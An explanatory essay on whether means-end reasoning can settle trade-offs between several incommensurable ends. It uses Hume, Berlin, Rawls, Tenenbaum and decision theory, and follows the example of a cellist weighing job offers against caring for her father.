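# Whether instrumental reason can weigh plural and incommensurable ends

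## Ends, means and the disputed claim

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as distinct from what to believe. Part of it is working out how to get something one already wants. Philosophers call this ability instrumental reason, and few doubt that people have it or that they do well to use it. They disagree far more about whether reason can also guide people in what to want.

Someone with a single goal only has to find the most effective way to reach it, but when several goals compete for the same time, money or attention, the person must also decide how much of one to give up for more of another. The disputed claim is that reasoning about means can never settle this trade-off, because that requires judging what the goals are worth. If the claim holds, it limits every arrangement in which one party sets the goals and another, such as a civil servant, a consultant or a computer,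 works out how to reach them.

### Ends and means

An end is something a person wants or values for its own sake, not only as a means to something else. For example, Ruth, a cellist in her forties, wants to care for her ailing father, make music and earn a living. The first two are plainly ends. People mostly want money for what it buys, but earning a living is also an end for Ruth if she values supporting herself and would still want to do so if a rich aunt offered to pay for everything.

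A means is anything that helps bring about an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes actions that cause the end, form part of it (as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata), meet a precondition for it, or avert something that would prevent it. Instrumental reasoning consists of finding and comparing such means, with the ends taken as given.

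People can fail at this without getting any fact wrong. The same entry reports an example from the philosopher John Broome, who imagines knowing that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. His beliefs are all true, but what he does doesn't fit what he intends.

### Instrumentalism

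A person can use instrumental reason without accepting instrumentalism, which is a doctrine about how far practical reason extends. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the view that people can choose the means to their ends more or less rationally, but the ends themselves cannot be more or less rational. He adds that reason can require someone to have or pursue one end rather than another only when this affects how far people attain their ends. An instrumentalist may therefore advise Ruth to drop a late ambition to sail round the world if it would wreck everything else she wants.

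The exception causes no problem when a person has only one end. But Ruth has three, and more of one usually means less of another. Unless one arrangement is better for all three, nobody can say which arrangement attains "her ends" to the greater extent without settling how much each end counts. One possible way to settle this is by the strength of her desires, since desires differ in strength on Fehige's own account.

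Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason discovers what is true and false, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. A passion, his word for both desires and emotions, represents nothing, since an angry man makes no more of a statement about the world than a thirsty one. So no passion can by itself conflict with reason. Hume allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the belief.

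Hume notoriously concluded from this that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not offend against reason. Nor does someone who chooses a good that he himself admits is the lesser one for him. The second example bears directly on trade-offs, because Hume supposed that a person could know which of two goods was the greater, want the other more, and commit no error of reason.

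Hume himself may not have been an instrumentalist. Several scholars read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, since on his account even the singer on the windowsill makes no mistake that reason could correct. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point to a related difficulty for his modern followers. The rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends is itself an objective norm, which binds them whether or not they feel like complying. Anyone who accepts this norm and rejects all others on principle needs to explain why it is different. A further objection is that people do not obviously have a reason to take a necessary step towards a worthless end. Both objections count against the doctrine that all practical reason is instrumental. They do not affect the disputed claim, which concerns what instrumental reason can accomplish and which instrumentalists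 and their critics can both accept.

Economists have built their discipline on a similar restraint about ends. According to Econlib, Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of behaviour as a relationship between given ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, an introductory chapter on the economists' model of choice, gives the example of Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots. On that model, he is irrational only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

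### Preferences, scales and trade-off rates

Peter's problem is how his preferences fit together. Decision theorists study this kind of fit and set aside the question of which desires are appropriate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains at the outset. Much of the later argument uses their vocabulary.

Suppose Ruth has three offers: a part-time teaching post near her father, a place in a touring orchestra, and a well-paid office job with long hours. She prefers one offer to another if she considers it more desirable. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. For example, if she prefers teaching to the orchestra and the orchestra to the office,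 she also prefers teaching to the office.

A well-known defence of transitivity is that a person whose preferences run in a circle can be led to lose money. If Ruth prefers teaching to the orchestra, the orchestra to the office, and the office to teaching, she would swap an office job for the orchestra, swap the orchestra for teaching, and then pay a small sum to swap teaching for the office. She would be back where she began with less money, and she could go round again. Completeness is harder to defend. The Encyclopedia entry compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and questions whether anyone should be able to rank them. The case for completeness depends largely on what a preference is. If preferences are only a record of choices, they are automatically complete, because people have to choose something. If they are judgements that one thing is better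 than another, a person may not have made the judgement, and many philosophers think that rationality does not require her to.

When preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, numbers can represent them. The economics chapter explains this with a sheet of lined paper. Ruth writes her options on it, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. The result is an ordinal utility function. Teaching, orchestra and office might get 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, because only the order of the numbers matters.

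A cardinal scale also shows how far apart the options are. The usual way to build one uses gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. With the office set at 0 and teaching at 1, Ruth is offered a choice between the orchestra for certain and a lottery that gives her teaching with some probability and the office otherwise. The probability is adjusted until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of teaching, the orchestra stands at ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. With the office at 1 and teaching at 5, the orchestra stands at 4, which is still three-quarters of the way from the office to teaching.

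Utility in this sense is an index of what a person already prefers, so neither scale measures worth, pleasure or usefulness. Teaching gets the higher number because Ruth prefers it.

A trade-off rate is how much of one end may be given up for a given gain in another. It is easily confused with how much circumstances require someone to give up. Suppose that, because of the train times, Ruth misses two evenings of music each time she visits her father. Anyone can learn this from a timetable. The timetable doesn't show how many evenings she would be prepared to give up for a visit, and that number may change. She might give up three evenings for the first visit of the month but not even one for the eighth.

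Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, treat this as the central problem of decisions with several objectives. When the consequences of every option are known, they argue, the decision maker must still say how much achievement on one objective he would give up for a fixed improvement on another. Their book *Decisions with multiple objectives* describes how a confused person can systematically probe his own feelings to choose responsibly. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies twelve important mistakes people make and holds that good decisions need trade-offs that adequately express the decision maker's values.

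If Ruth had complete preferences over every possible month, we could infer her rates from them. For example, if she is indifferent between two months, and the second has one more visit and three fewer evenings of music, her rate at that point is three evenings for a visit. This doesn't show whether she ranks the months as she does because of what she thinks visits and music are worth, or whether talk of worth only summarises her ranking.

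### Agreed ends and technical questions

The political theorist Isaiah Berlin began *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), a lecture he first delivered and published in 1958, by saying that political theory depends on disagreement about the ends of life. Where people agree on ends, Berlin argued, only questions of means remain, and these are technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines", like arguments between engineers or doctors.

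Taken alone, the remark suggests that people can set the ends and leave machines to find the means. This requires people to agree on more than a list of ends. Ruth and her brother may agree that their father's care, her music and her income all matter, and still quarrel about the orchestra. Their disagreement becomes technical only once they also agree on the rates at which to trade these ends against each other. Similarly, one of Berlin's doctors can tell a patient how many months a treatment is likely to add and how much pain it is likely to cause, but those figures do not include how many added months this patient would accept that much pain for.

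Berlin did not expect such agreement. Towards the end of the lecture he wrote that human goals are many, not all commensurable, and in perpetual rivalry. He rejected the assumption that all values can be graded on one scale, because it would make moral decision a calculation that a slide rule could in principle perform.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

The disputed claim, as people usually put it, contains more than one thesis. It helps to set them apart:

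- (a) Means-end reasoning takes trade-off rates as input and cannot produce them.
- (b) Producing them requires judging what the ends are worth.
- (c) There is a correct ranking for that judgement to find.

In conversation, people often move from one of these claims to another without arguing for each. If Ruth's brother tells her that no spreadsheet can settle her choice between teaching and the orchestra, he is asserting (a). If he adds that she will therefore have to decide how much music is worth beside their father's care, he has moved to (b). When he concludes that their father obviously comes first and that she would be making a mistake to go on tour, he is relying on (c). He may be right each time, but he has given her no argument for the second step or the third.

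A follower of Hume can accept (a) without going further. On this view the rates come from outside means-end reasoning, but they may simply reflect the strengths of Ruth's desires and need not involve any judgement of worth. Habit or a coin toss would also produce a rate of sorts. Berlin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, held that values have no common currency and that many conflicts between them have no single right answer. A follower of Berlin can say that Ruth must judge what her ends are worth, but deny that there is a correct ranking of them.

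Those who think that some things are valuable regardless of what anyone desires are the most likely to accept all three. Even for them, (c) is a further step, because caring for a parent and making music might both have real worth without any fixed ranking between them. Even if there were a correct ranking, that would not establish (b), because Ruth could set her rates by the strength of her desires, without judging anything, and get the ranking wrong.

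Claim (a) has opponents too. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Myth of Egoism*, observes that many philosophers believe in a principle of reason that directs each individual to maximise the satisfaction of his own interests, and that this is "supposedly" compatible with all practical reasons being instrumental. If the principle did belong to instrumental reason, means-end reasoning could work out Ruth's rates by finding those that gave her the most satisfaction overall. A defender of (a) will reply that the principle adds a new end, overall satisfaction, and turns care, music and income into means to it.

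An argument that weakens one claim may therefore leave the others unaffected. If some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better nor are they equally good, then (c) would not hold for every choice, but this would not count against (a).

Ruth can ask herself what she would give up, but an AI system that allots home-care visits among several hundred families serves people whose ends differ and who would answer that question differently. If (a) is true, a more powerful search through possible schedules will not supply the rates for trading one end against another, so they will have to come from the families, a public body, the designers or the system itself. If (b) is also true, whoever sets those rates has judged what other people's ends are worth, perhaps without noticing. Claim (c) affects how to choose who sets them. If there is a correct ranking of ends, it makes sense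 to look for the most reliable judge, human or machine. Otherwise no judge can be more reliable than another, and the choice depends on who has the standing to decide for the others.

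## What means-end reasoning can do with several ends

Even if means-end reasoning cannot produce trade-off rates, a person can make some progress without them. Ruth can reject some options outright, look for actions that serve two ends at once, rearrange her week, and stop when each end is met well enough. She has to be careful with the later steps, because she can make a trade-off there without noticing.

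### Dropping dominated options

Suppose the office job has fallen through and Ruth now has five offers. She scores each offer from 0 to 10 on each of her three ends separately.

| Offer | Care | Music | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: teaching post near her father | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B: touring orchestra | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| C: teaching post a little further away | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| D: second touring orchestra | 3 | 8 | 5 |
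| E: half-time job at a concert hall | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A is better than C for care and income and equal to it for music, so Ruth loses nothing by rejecting C. A dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good for every end and better for at least one. B dominates D by one point for music. The remaining offers, A, B and E, are undominated, or Pareto-optimal.

Ruth has only compared scores within a column, so only the order of the offers for each end matters. Adding up the rows would put B first with 17 points, ahead of E with 16 and A with 15, but only because the sum treats a point of care as worth a point of music, which is already a trade-off rate. Dominance cannot settle the choice between A, which offers five more points of care, and B, which offers seven more of music at the same income. At a constant rate, A is better if Ruth would give up more than 1.4 points of music for a point of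 care, and B is better if she would give up less.

It also doesn't show that the rejected offers are worse than every remaining offer. D scores six points higher than A on music, and Ruth rejected it only because B was available. If the first orchestra fills its vacancy, she should reconsider D.

### Rawls's counting principles

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, lists three principles for choosing between short-term plans:

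- Effective means: achieve a given end at the least cost, or use given means to achieve as much of the end as possible.
- Inclusiveness: prefer a plan that achieves all the aims of another plan and at least one more.
- Greater likelihood: if two plans have roughly the same aims, prefer the one that gives some of them a better chance and none a worse one.

Rawls illustrates inclusiveness with a holiday. If a traveller can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and other things she wants besides, she should go to Paris. Inclusiveness is dominance when each aim is either achieved or not, and greater likelihood is dominance in the chances of achieving each aim. Rawls calls all three principles "counting principles" because a person applies them by counting aims or estimating chances, without judging how much she wants each thing.

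Rawls accepts that the counting principles often don't settle which plan to choose. They may leave what he calls a maximal class of plans, none better or worse than another, and a person must then often rely on knowing how strongly she wants each thing. He also describes every plan in this class as superior to every plan outside it, but the counting principles alone do not establish that, as A and D show.

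Before she reaches that point, a person can re-examine her aims. The traveller may realise that she wanted to visit both cities to study certain styles of art, and that Paris is at least as good for all of them. But Rawls concedes that she may be stuck if she wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum. Ruth could ask what she means by making music. If she decided that teaching the cello counted as fully as playing on stage, A might score 9 for music and would then dominate B. She would need no trade-off rate, but she would have changed or clarified one of her ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that this sort of reflection does not fit neatly into instrumental reasoning, since people must specify a vague end before they can look for means to it.

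### Why dominance weakens as ends multiply

Dominance removed two of Ruth's five offers. In general, the number of options it leaves depends heavily on the number of ends. Among 1,000 options whose scores for different ends are independent, with no ties, exactly one is undominated when there is one end. The expected number is about 7.5 with two ends and 28.8 with three.

These figures come from a simple recursion. If E(n, k) is the expected number of undominated options among n options with k ends, then

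E(n, k) = E(1, k − 1)/1 + E(2, k − 1)/2 + … + E(n, k − 1)/n, with E(n, 1) = 1.

This follows from ranking the options from best to worst on one end. Only options ranked above the one in place i can dominate it, and one does if it is also better on all the other ends. The option in place i is therefore undominated exactly when none of the first i options dominates it on the remaining k − 1 ends. Because the scores are independent, each of those i options has the same chance of being undominated on those ends, which is E(i, k − 1)/i. Adding the chances for every place gives the expected number of undominated options. For two ends, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

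The same calculation gives about 76 undominated options for four ends, 157 for five and 537 for eight. In *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, Jacobovic and Zuk (2021) express the recursion as a probability. They prove that, as the number of options grows, the chance that any given option is undominated tends to zero if the number of ends grows more slowly than the natural logarithm of the number of options, and to one if it grows faster. For 1,000 options that logarithm is about 6.9. Scoring options more coarsely, for example as yes or no, changes this threshold only by a constant factor.

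Real ends are seldom independent. If options that serve one end well tend to serve the others too, dominance rules out more options. If the ends compete for the same hours, as Ruth's do, it rules out fewer, and if every gain for one end is a loss for another, it rules out none.

### Shared means, scheduling and enough

Ruth can also look for new options. Jonathan Way, in his entry *Instrumental Rationality* for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that flying may be the best way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route may make more sense if it lets the traveller visit friends. If Ruth took the job at the concert hall and practised at her father's house, where he likes to listen, she might raise both care and music from 5 to 6. This version of E dominates the old one but still does not dominate A or B.

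Scheduling helps in a similar way. Rawls says planning partly involves putting activities in an order that lets a person satisfy related desires harmoniously. If a rehearsal clashes with her father's clinic appointment, Ruth can move one of them. But she still has to divide a fixed number of hours between her ends. Rawls has people allot time and energy partly according to the intensity of their wants, so his account of scheduling already draws on more than counting. He also recommends postponing a decision to keep alternatives open while one is unsure, but this works only until an offer lapses.

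Another approach, which economists and philosophers call satisficing, is to set a sufficient level for each end and accept an option that meets them all. If Ruth requires at least 5 for every end, only E qualifies. If she requires at least 7 for both care and music, no option qualifies, and she faces the trade-off problem again because she must decide which level to lower and by how much.

Even when an option meets the required levels, it matters how those levels were set. Suppose a nurse tells Ruth that her father needs three visits a week to take his medicine safely, and Ruth knows from experience that her playing deteriorates if she practises on fewer than four evenings. Each level depends on one end alone, so if a week has room for both, she can meet them without comparing care with music. But if she chose 5 and 5 because that seemed a fair division, she already traded care off against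 music when she set the levels.

Stopping at "enough" can also leave someone with a dominated option. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, imagines buying a pair of shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend tells him that Toronto has dozens more shops, where he would very probably find a nicer pair for less money. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to stop there for its own sake or only because searching has costs. According to *Rationality Within Reason* (1992), a satisficer stops because what she has found is good enough, while a careful optimiser stops because the expected gain from finding something better is less than the cost of looking. *We Are Optimizers* argues that the case for the satisficer's rule fails and that optimisers can accommodate what is sensible in the rule. The disagreement matters for Ruth because an optimiser has to put the gain and the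 cost on one scale. If her sufficient levels are only a shortcut to the best result overall, she still needs trade-off rates to identify that result.

### A single dominant end

Someone with one supreme end would avoid the difficulty of weighing several. Rawls calls this a dominant end. It takes absolute precedence, and the person values everything else as a means to it. This sense of "dominant" is unrelated to one option dominating another. His example is Ignatius of Loyola, founder of the Jesuits, for whom the end was to serve God and so save one's soul. Loyola held that people should prefer health to sickness or riches to poverty only for the sake of that end. All practical reasoning would then concern means, and only ignorance or difficult calculations could prevent a decision.

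Rawls admits that subordinating all our aims to one end breaks none of the counting principles, but he writes that it still "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". An instrumentalist cannot endorse that verdict, because it criticises an end. He can say only that most people, including Ruth, don't subordinate their aims in this way.

Rawls argues that a person who chooses pleasure as the supreme end must still decide between a brief intense pleasure and a long mild one, because pleasures differ in kind, intensity and duration. Pleasure may look like a more humane choice than other supreme ends, since people find it in so many activities, but choosing it does not provide a way to compare pleasures with each other or with pains. Petrarch thought that a thousand pleasures were not worth one pain, and anyone who agrees or disagrees with him is already using a standard that does not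 come from the idea of pleasure.

### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum questions whether people need trade-off rates to be instrumentally rational. He developed this view in his book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) and summarised it in an article, *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023). He begins with actions that take time, such as writing a book, rather than with an agent's preferences at a moment, as decision theorists usually do. He also begins with indeterminate ends, meaning ends for which the agent has not fully specified what would count as achieving them. Someone writing a book may not have decided how long or how good it must be, or when she must finish it.

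On Tenenbaum's account, an instrumentally rational person takes sufficient means to the ends she is pursuing and does not pursue ends that she cannot achieve together, but she need not rank them. Tenenbaum asks whether a life in which he reads 3,182 novels and barely does his job is better than one in which he reads 3,181 and works slightly more. His ends do not determine the answer, and he thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should not require them to. He argues that if such a theory permits even the outrageous preferences Hume described, it should also permit ends without an exact ranking.

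Tenenbaum illustrates this with someone who bakes a cake while listening to the radio. One more millisecond of listening never ruins the cake, so at each moment the baker may prefer to go on listening. If he always does so, there will be no cake. Yet no moment is the last at which he can rationally stop. Tenenbaum concludes that the baker may return to the cake at any point, even against his preference at that moment, and that he must do so often enough to finish it. Someone can therefore be rational at every moment and still irrational over the whole afternoon. There is also no best combination of baking and radio, since the baker could always have listened for slightly longer. The right standard is "enough" of each, even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation.

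Tenenbaum argues against the objection that there must be a best stopping point, even if nobody can find it. He uses a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a scientist fits a person with a device that gives electric shocks and pays her $100,000 each time she permanently raises the current by a step too small to notice, or nearly so. Every step looks worthwhile, but at the highest settings she would return all the money to be free of the pain. If there were a last rational setting, it would be irrational to take the next step. But if someone already had as much pain from a bad back as that setting causes, it seems reasonable for her to accept a single offer of $100,000 for the same tiny increase. Tenenbaum infers that no particular step is the mistake, and that the person with the device must stop somewhere in time to keep an acceptably comfortable life.

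Tenenbaum's account fits much of Ruth's life. Over ten years she might visit her father on some evenings and play music on others, earn enough, and do reasonably well by all three ends without ever deciding how many evenings of music a visit is worth. An observer could later calculate the ratio of music evenings to visits, but Ruth would not have used it, and a somewhat different ratio would have served her equally well. His account also keeps the principle of dominance. If one hike is better than another for exercise, scenery and family time, and nothing else is at stake, the hiker's ends give him a reason to prefer it.

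### When two ends collide once

Tenenbaum gives the example of a devoted singer who takes up marathon running and finds that she cannot both sing as much as possible and run as well as possible. She must revise at least one of these ends. He says his theory is "completely neutral" on how she should do so. In her case a compromise is easy, because she can sing on some days and run on others.

Ruth may not always have that freedom. Suppose doctors expect her father to die during the night, and that evening she is due to give the only performance of a piece that a dying friend wrote for her. She intends to be with her father when he dies and to give the performance. She cannot postpone either, and she would achieve neither if she split her time between them.

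Tenenbaum could reply that Ruth's broader ends survive either choice, since one absence would not undo years of care and one cancelled concert would not stop her being a musician. If those were her only ends, she could rationally go to either place. But she also has two specific ends for that evening, and one will fail completely. Way gives a milder case, in which someone wants to finish a paper tonight and also to see the last showing of a film. He writes that wanting both is not irrational, but intending both would be. Ruth must therefore drop one of her intentions, and Tenenbaum's two requirements do not determine which.

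Ruth might already have a further end of putting her father first. Tenenbaum allows for such ends. In his example, he is watching his football team while his child is in distress, and a higher-order end of giving priority to the child settles what he should do. But if Ruth has an end like this, she starts with it, and means-end reasoning has not produced it.

His theory therefore does not refute claim (a), but it does undermine the further assumption that someone without trade-off rates must be failing at instrumental reasoning. Ruth can go for years without them. Even on the night of the concert, she makes no instrumental mistake whichever intention she drops, though she still has to decide which one to drop.

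Her choice between A, B and E is partly like this. She can accept only one offer, and the others will lapse. Afterwards she will again have years to make adjustments, since even a touring musician comes home between tours. Tenenbaum explains how she could use those years rationally without ranking her ends, but she has to accept an offer first.

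## Whether strength of desire can set the trade-offs

Ruth has to accept one of her offers, and an instrumentalist can suggest a way to choose. People want some things more than others, so her desire for each end has a strength. If she knows these strengths, she can use them to weight her ends, add up the score for each offer and take the highest, without asking what care or music is worth.

Suppose a point of care matters to her three times as much as a point of income, and a point of music matters twice as much as a point of income. With her earlier scores, the teaching post near her father comes to 3 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 5 = 33, the touring orchestra to 32 and the half-time job at the concert hall to 31. On these figures she should teach. Someone who reasons like this can accept claim (a), because the strengths of her desires are inputs to the sum, and still reject claim (b), because nobody has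 judged what anything is worth.

To do the sum, Ruth needs strengths of desire for particular amounts of care and music, or for whole arrangements that combine them. The strength of her desire for care in general does not set a rate for trading care against music. She may want her father looked after more than she wants to play, and still want the next evening of music more than the next visit because she saw him yesterday. She also needs to know what strength is and how to measure it.

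### How pleasant the thought would be

On Fehige's account, a desire is roughly a pleasant thought. A state of affairs is dear to a person if imagining it vividly and correctly would please her. She need not be thinking of it now. A plumber mending a dripping tap has no attention to spare for his children, but they are dear to him because of how he would feel if he thought of them. Because joy makes a thought a desire, stronger joy makes it a stronger desire. Distress at the thought of the opposite also counts.

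Everyday feelings are too erratic to use as a direct measure of desire. Someone may be in such a bad mood that nothing cheers her, or so used to her cosy flat that she feels nothing at the thought of living there. Fehige suggests asking whether, in a cool hour, sober and undisturbed, she would be happier imagining the thing than imagining its absence. What she wants need not be pleasure, since a person can be pleased now at the thought that flowers will grow on her grave.

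This account suits trade-offs because a state of affairs can be as detailed as one likes. Ruth can imagine two whole months that divide her evenings differently between visits and music. If the two thoughts please her equally, she has a trade-off rate. Fehige weighs desires only by their strength, so the desire to care for a parent gets no extra weight for being admirable.

A simpler proposal would define the stronger desire as the one that the person acts on. Fehige rejects definitions of desire as a mere disposition to act, because a tendency does not justify anything. He imagines asking a friend whether it was wise to buy an early Rembrandt and hearing, "Yes, for I had a tendency to." The proposal would not help Ruth either, since she would have to choose before she could find out which desire was stronger.

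Fehige acknowledges that he has not connected his account to the technicalities of decision theory and that he says little about the different ways thoughts can be pleasant or unpleasant. The second gap matters here because the thought of one month may fill Ruth with tenderness and relief, and the thought of the other with excitement and some guilt. Rawls's point that the idea of pleasure provides no way to compare different pleasures also applies to pleasant thoughts. Ruth may find one thought more pleasant than the other, but Fehige's account does not guarantee that she will.

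The cool hour raises another difficulty. Fehige says the details of his definition "can be rigged" to let desire play its part in a theory of rationality. Suppose Ruth wants the orchestra most on the night after a concert and the teaching post most on the way home from the hospital. If her brother dismisses the first mood as a distortion and trusts the second, he has arguably already decided which end should count for more. Fehige could reply that the conditions concern only how clearly she imagines each prospect. That would exclude desires shaped by drugs or daydreams, but Ruth may imagine both jobs perfectly clearly on both evenings.

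### Calm and violent passions

Hume gave instrumentalism its best-known slogan, but he also gave reasons to distrust how strong a desire feels. In *Of the will and direct passions*, the part of the *Treatise* that contains the slogan, he distinguished calm passions from violent ones. Calm passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, produce little emotion, and people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Resentment at an injury is a violent passion. Hume warned against confusing calm passions with weak ones or violent passions with strong ones. A passion that has become a settled principle of action usually causes no agitation, because everything else has given way to it.

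Ruth's concern for her father may be like this. She drives to his house every Tuesday and feels little on the way, while the thought of a solo makes her heart race. Her agitation suggests that music matters more to her than caring for him, but her habits suggest the opposite. Fehige's test improves on counting present feelings, since imagining her father alone every Tuesday might distress her badly.

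But Hume also thought that the violence of a passion depends on circumstances that have little to do with the end. A good that arouses only a calm passion when it is remote can arouse a violent one when it is near. Opposition and uncertainty also heighten passions, and he noted that politicians make news more affecting by exciting a person's curiosity and then delaying satisfying it. If the orchestra's offer lapses on Friday and the school will wait until June, Ruth may want the orchestra more keenly for that reason alone.

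The alternative is to measure a passion by its influence on the will. Hume's distinction between a passion's violence and its strength suggests this measure, but he added that either the calm or the violent passions may prevail, depending on the person's general character or present disposition. An observer could learn from Ruth's choice which passion prevailed that day, but Ruth could not use that result to make the choice.

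A deeper problem is that if Ruth sets her rates by strength of desire, they may conflict with her own view of which good is greater. In his remark about preferring one's acknowledged lesser good, Hume explained that circumstances can make a trivial good arouse a stronger desire than the most valuable enjoyment, much as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds. Nor does his theory require Ruth to follow the stronger desire. If she took effective steps towards the end she wanted less, and her beliefs were all true, Hume would find no error of reason.

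The rule that stronger desires should count for more therefore needs its own defence. Way separates the view that means-end principles are the only principles of practical rationality from the view that what people have reason to do depends on their desires. Weighing by strength belongs with the second view. Fehige defends it by arguing that a person's good consists in the fulfilment of her desires and that it is irrational not to do what one believes is best for oneself, though Hume would not have accepted the second claim.

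### Reading strength from gambles

Decision theorists can avoid the trouble with feelings by looking at preferences between gambles. Way reports that people often understand expected utility theory as a developed form of the idea that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their desires. Its central result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A person's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must meet two further conditions:

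- Continuity: if she prefers one lottery to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good to her as the second.
- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.

We can assign each outcome a number such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher, if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, which will matter when we add up different people's utilities in John Harsanyi's theorem.

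Ruth can assign a utility to the job at the concert hall using the same kind of gamble as before. Let her best outcome, a permanent seat in an orchestra in her father's town, have utility 1, and her worst, having no work, have utility 0. If she is indifferent between getting the job for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the job has utility 0.7.

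To arrive at 70%, Ruth had to compare a job that offers a moderate amount of care, music and income with a chance of having plenty of all three and a risk of losing most of them. She did whatever weighing this involved before anyone wrote down 0.7. The number also reflects her attitude to risk. A more cautious cellist who cared just as much about each end might not gamble until the chance reached 85%.

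Some decision theorists would object that the desires exist before the gamble, which only measures them. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes this reading of utility from one on which utility only restates a person's preferences. Claim (a) is compatible with both, because the calculation still starts from something Ruth brings to it, either a desire of a certain strength or a preference.

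The calculation can derive many new preferences from a few settled ones. Suppose a desk job at a music school has a utility of 0.4 for Ruth. A coin toss between that job and the concert hall then has a utility of 0.55, so she should prefer a 60% chance of her best outcome to the coin toss, even if she has never compared the two. But if she finds on reflection that she prefers the coin toss, the four conditions show only that her preferences are inconsistent, not which one she should give up.

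### When there is no single number

Ruth's preferences may be incomplete. Suppose she would rather join the touring orchestra than gamble if her chance of winning is below 55%, and would rather gamble if it is above 80%. Between those figures she has no settled preference, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent at 60%, she would prefer the gamble at 70%, because the odds would be better. So no single number gives the utility of the orchestra.

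Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable. The mathematician Robert Aumann dropped completeness in 1962 and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise the theory that grew out of his work, which Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok, among others, later extended and clarified (2004). A set U of utility functions replaces the single function, and for any two lotteries p and q:

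p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

If p scores higher on some functions in U and q scores higher on others, the person does not rank p against q. If U contains only one function, the theory reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Ruth's set might run from a function that leans towards care to one that leans towards music, with the rest in between.

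| Option | Leaning to care | Leaning to music |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching post near her father | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Touring orchestra | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Concert hall | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Desk job at a music school | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every function ranks the desk job last, so Ruth can reject it. None of the other three options beats another on every function. A small pay rise that lifted the concert hall to 0.71 would not change this. Some philosophers use this pattern to argue that such options are not equally good. The rule works like dominance, with utility functions in place of ends, and similarly lets Ruth discard some options but still leaves her to choose among the rest.

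It also has an odd consequence. A coin toss between the teaching post and the touring orchestra has an expected utility of 0.675 on both functions, and on all those in between if one job's utility rises by as much as the other's falls. Ruth must therefore prefer the concert hall to the coin toss, although she does not prefer it to either job the toss could give her. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this conflict is general. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Independence is incompatible with Negative Dominance, the principle that someone prefers one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper favours giving up Independence and looking for a new decision theory. Decision theorists have not agreed how to calculate with strengths that are only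 partly settled.

### One set of ends, two rates

A person who gives a definite answer may still give a different one when the question is asked differently. Kim describes an experiment that Fischer and colleagues published in 1999. College students imagined two job offers that differed only in salary and vacation. One paid $31,500 with 15 days off, and the other paid $36,500 with 5 days off. The students chose between them. After some distractions, they saw the lower-paid offer again beside a job with 5 days off and no stated salary, and filled in the salary that would make them indifferent between the two.

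Most students chose the higher-paid job in the first task but filled in a salary above $36,500 in the second, which implies they preferred the job with more vacation. The offers differ by $5,000 and ten days off, so their choices imply that a day off was worth less than $500 to them on average, while their answers in the second task imply that it was worth more.

Kim adds that researchers have replicated such reversals in many settings, including real-life betting. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) treats discrepancies between choosing and matching as evidence that people lack a clear preference between some pairs of options. Fehige's account does not show which answer is mistaken. He might say that the students had not fully imagined the jobs, and that a proper effort would uncover what they really wanted. But it is hard to see why either filling in a salary or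 choosing should require fuller imagining than the other.

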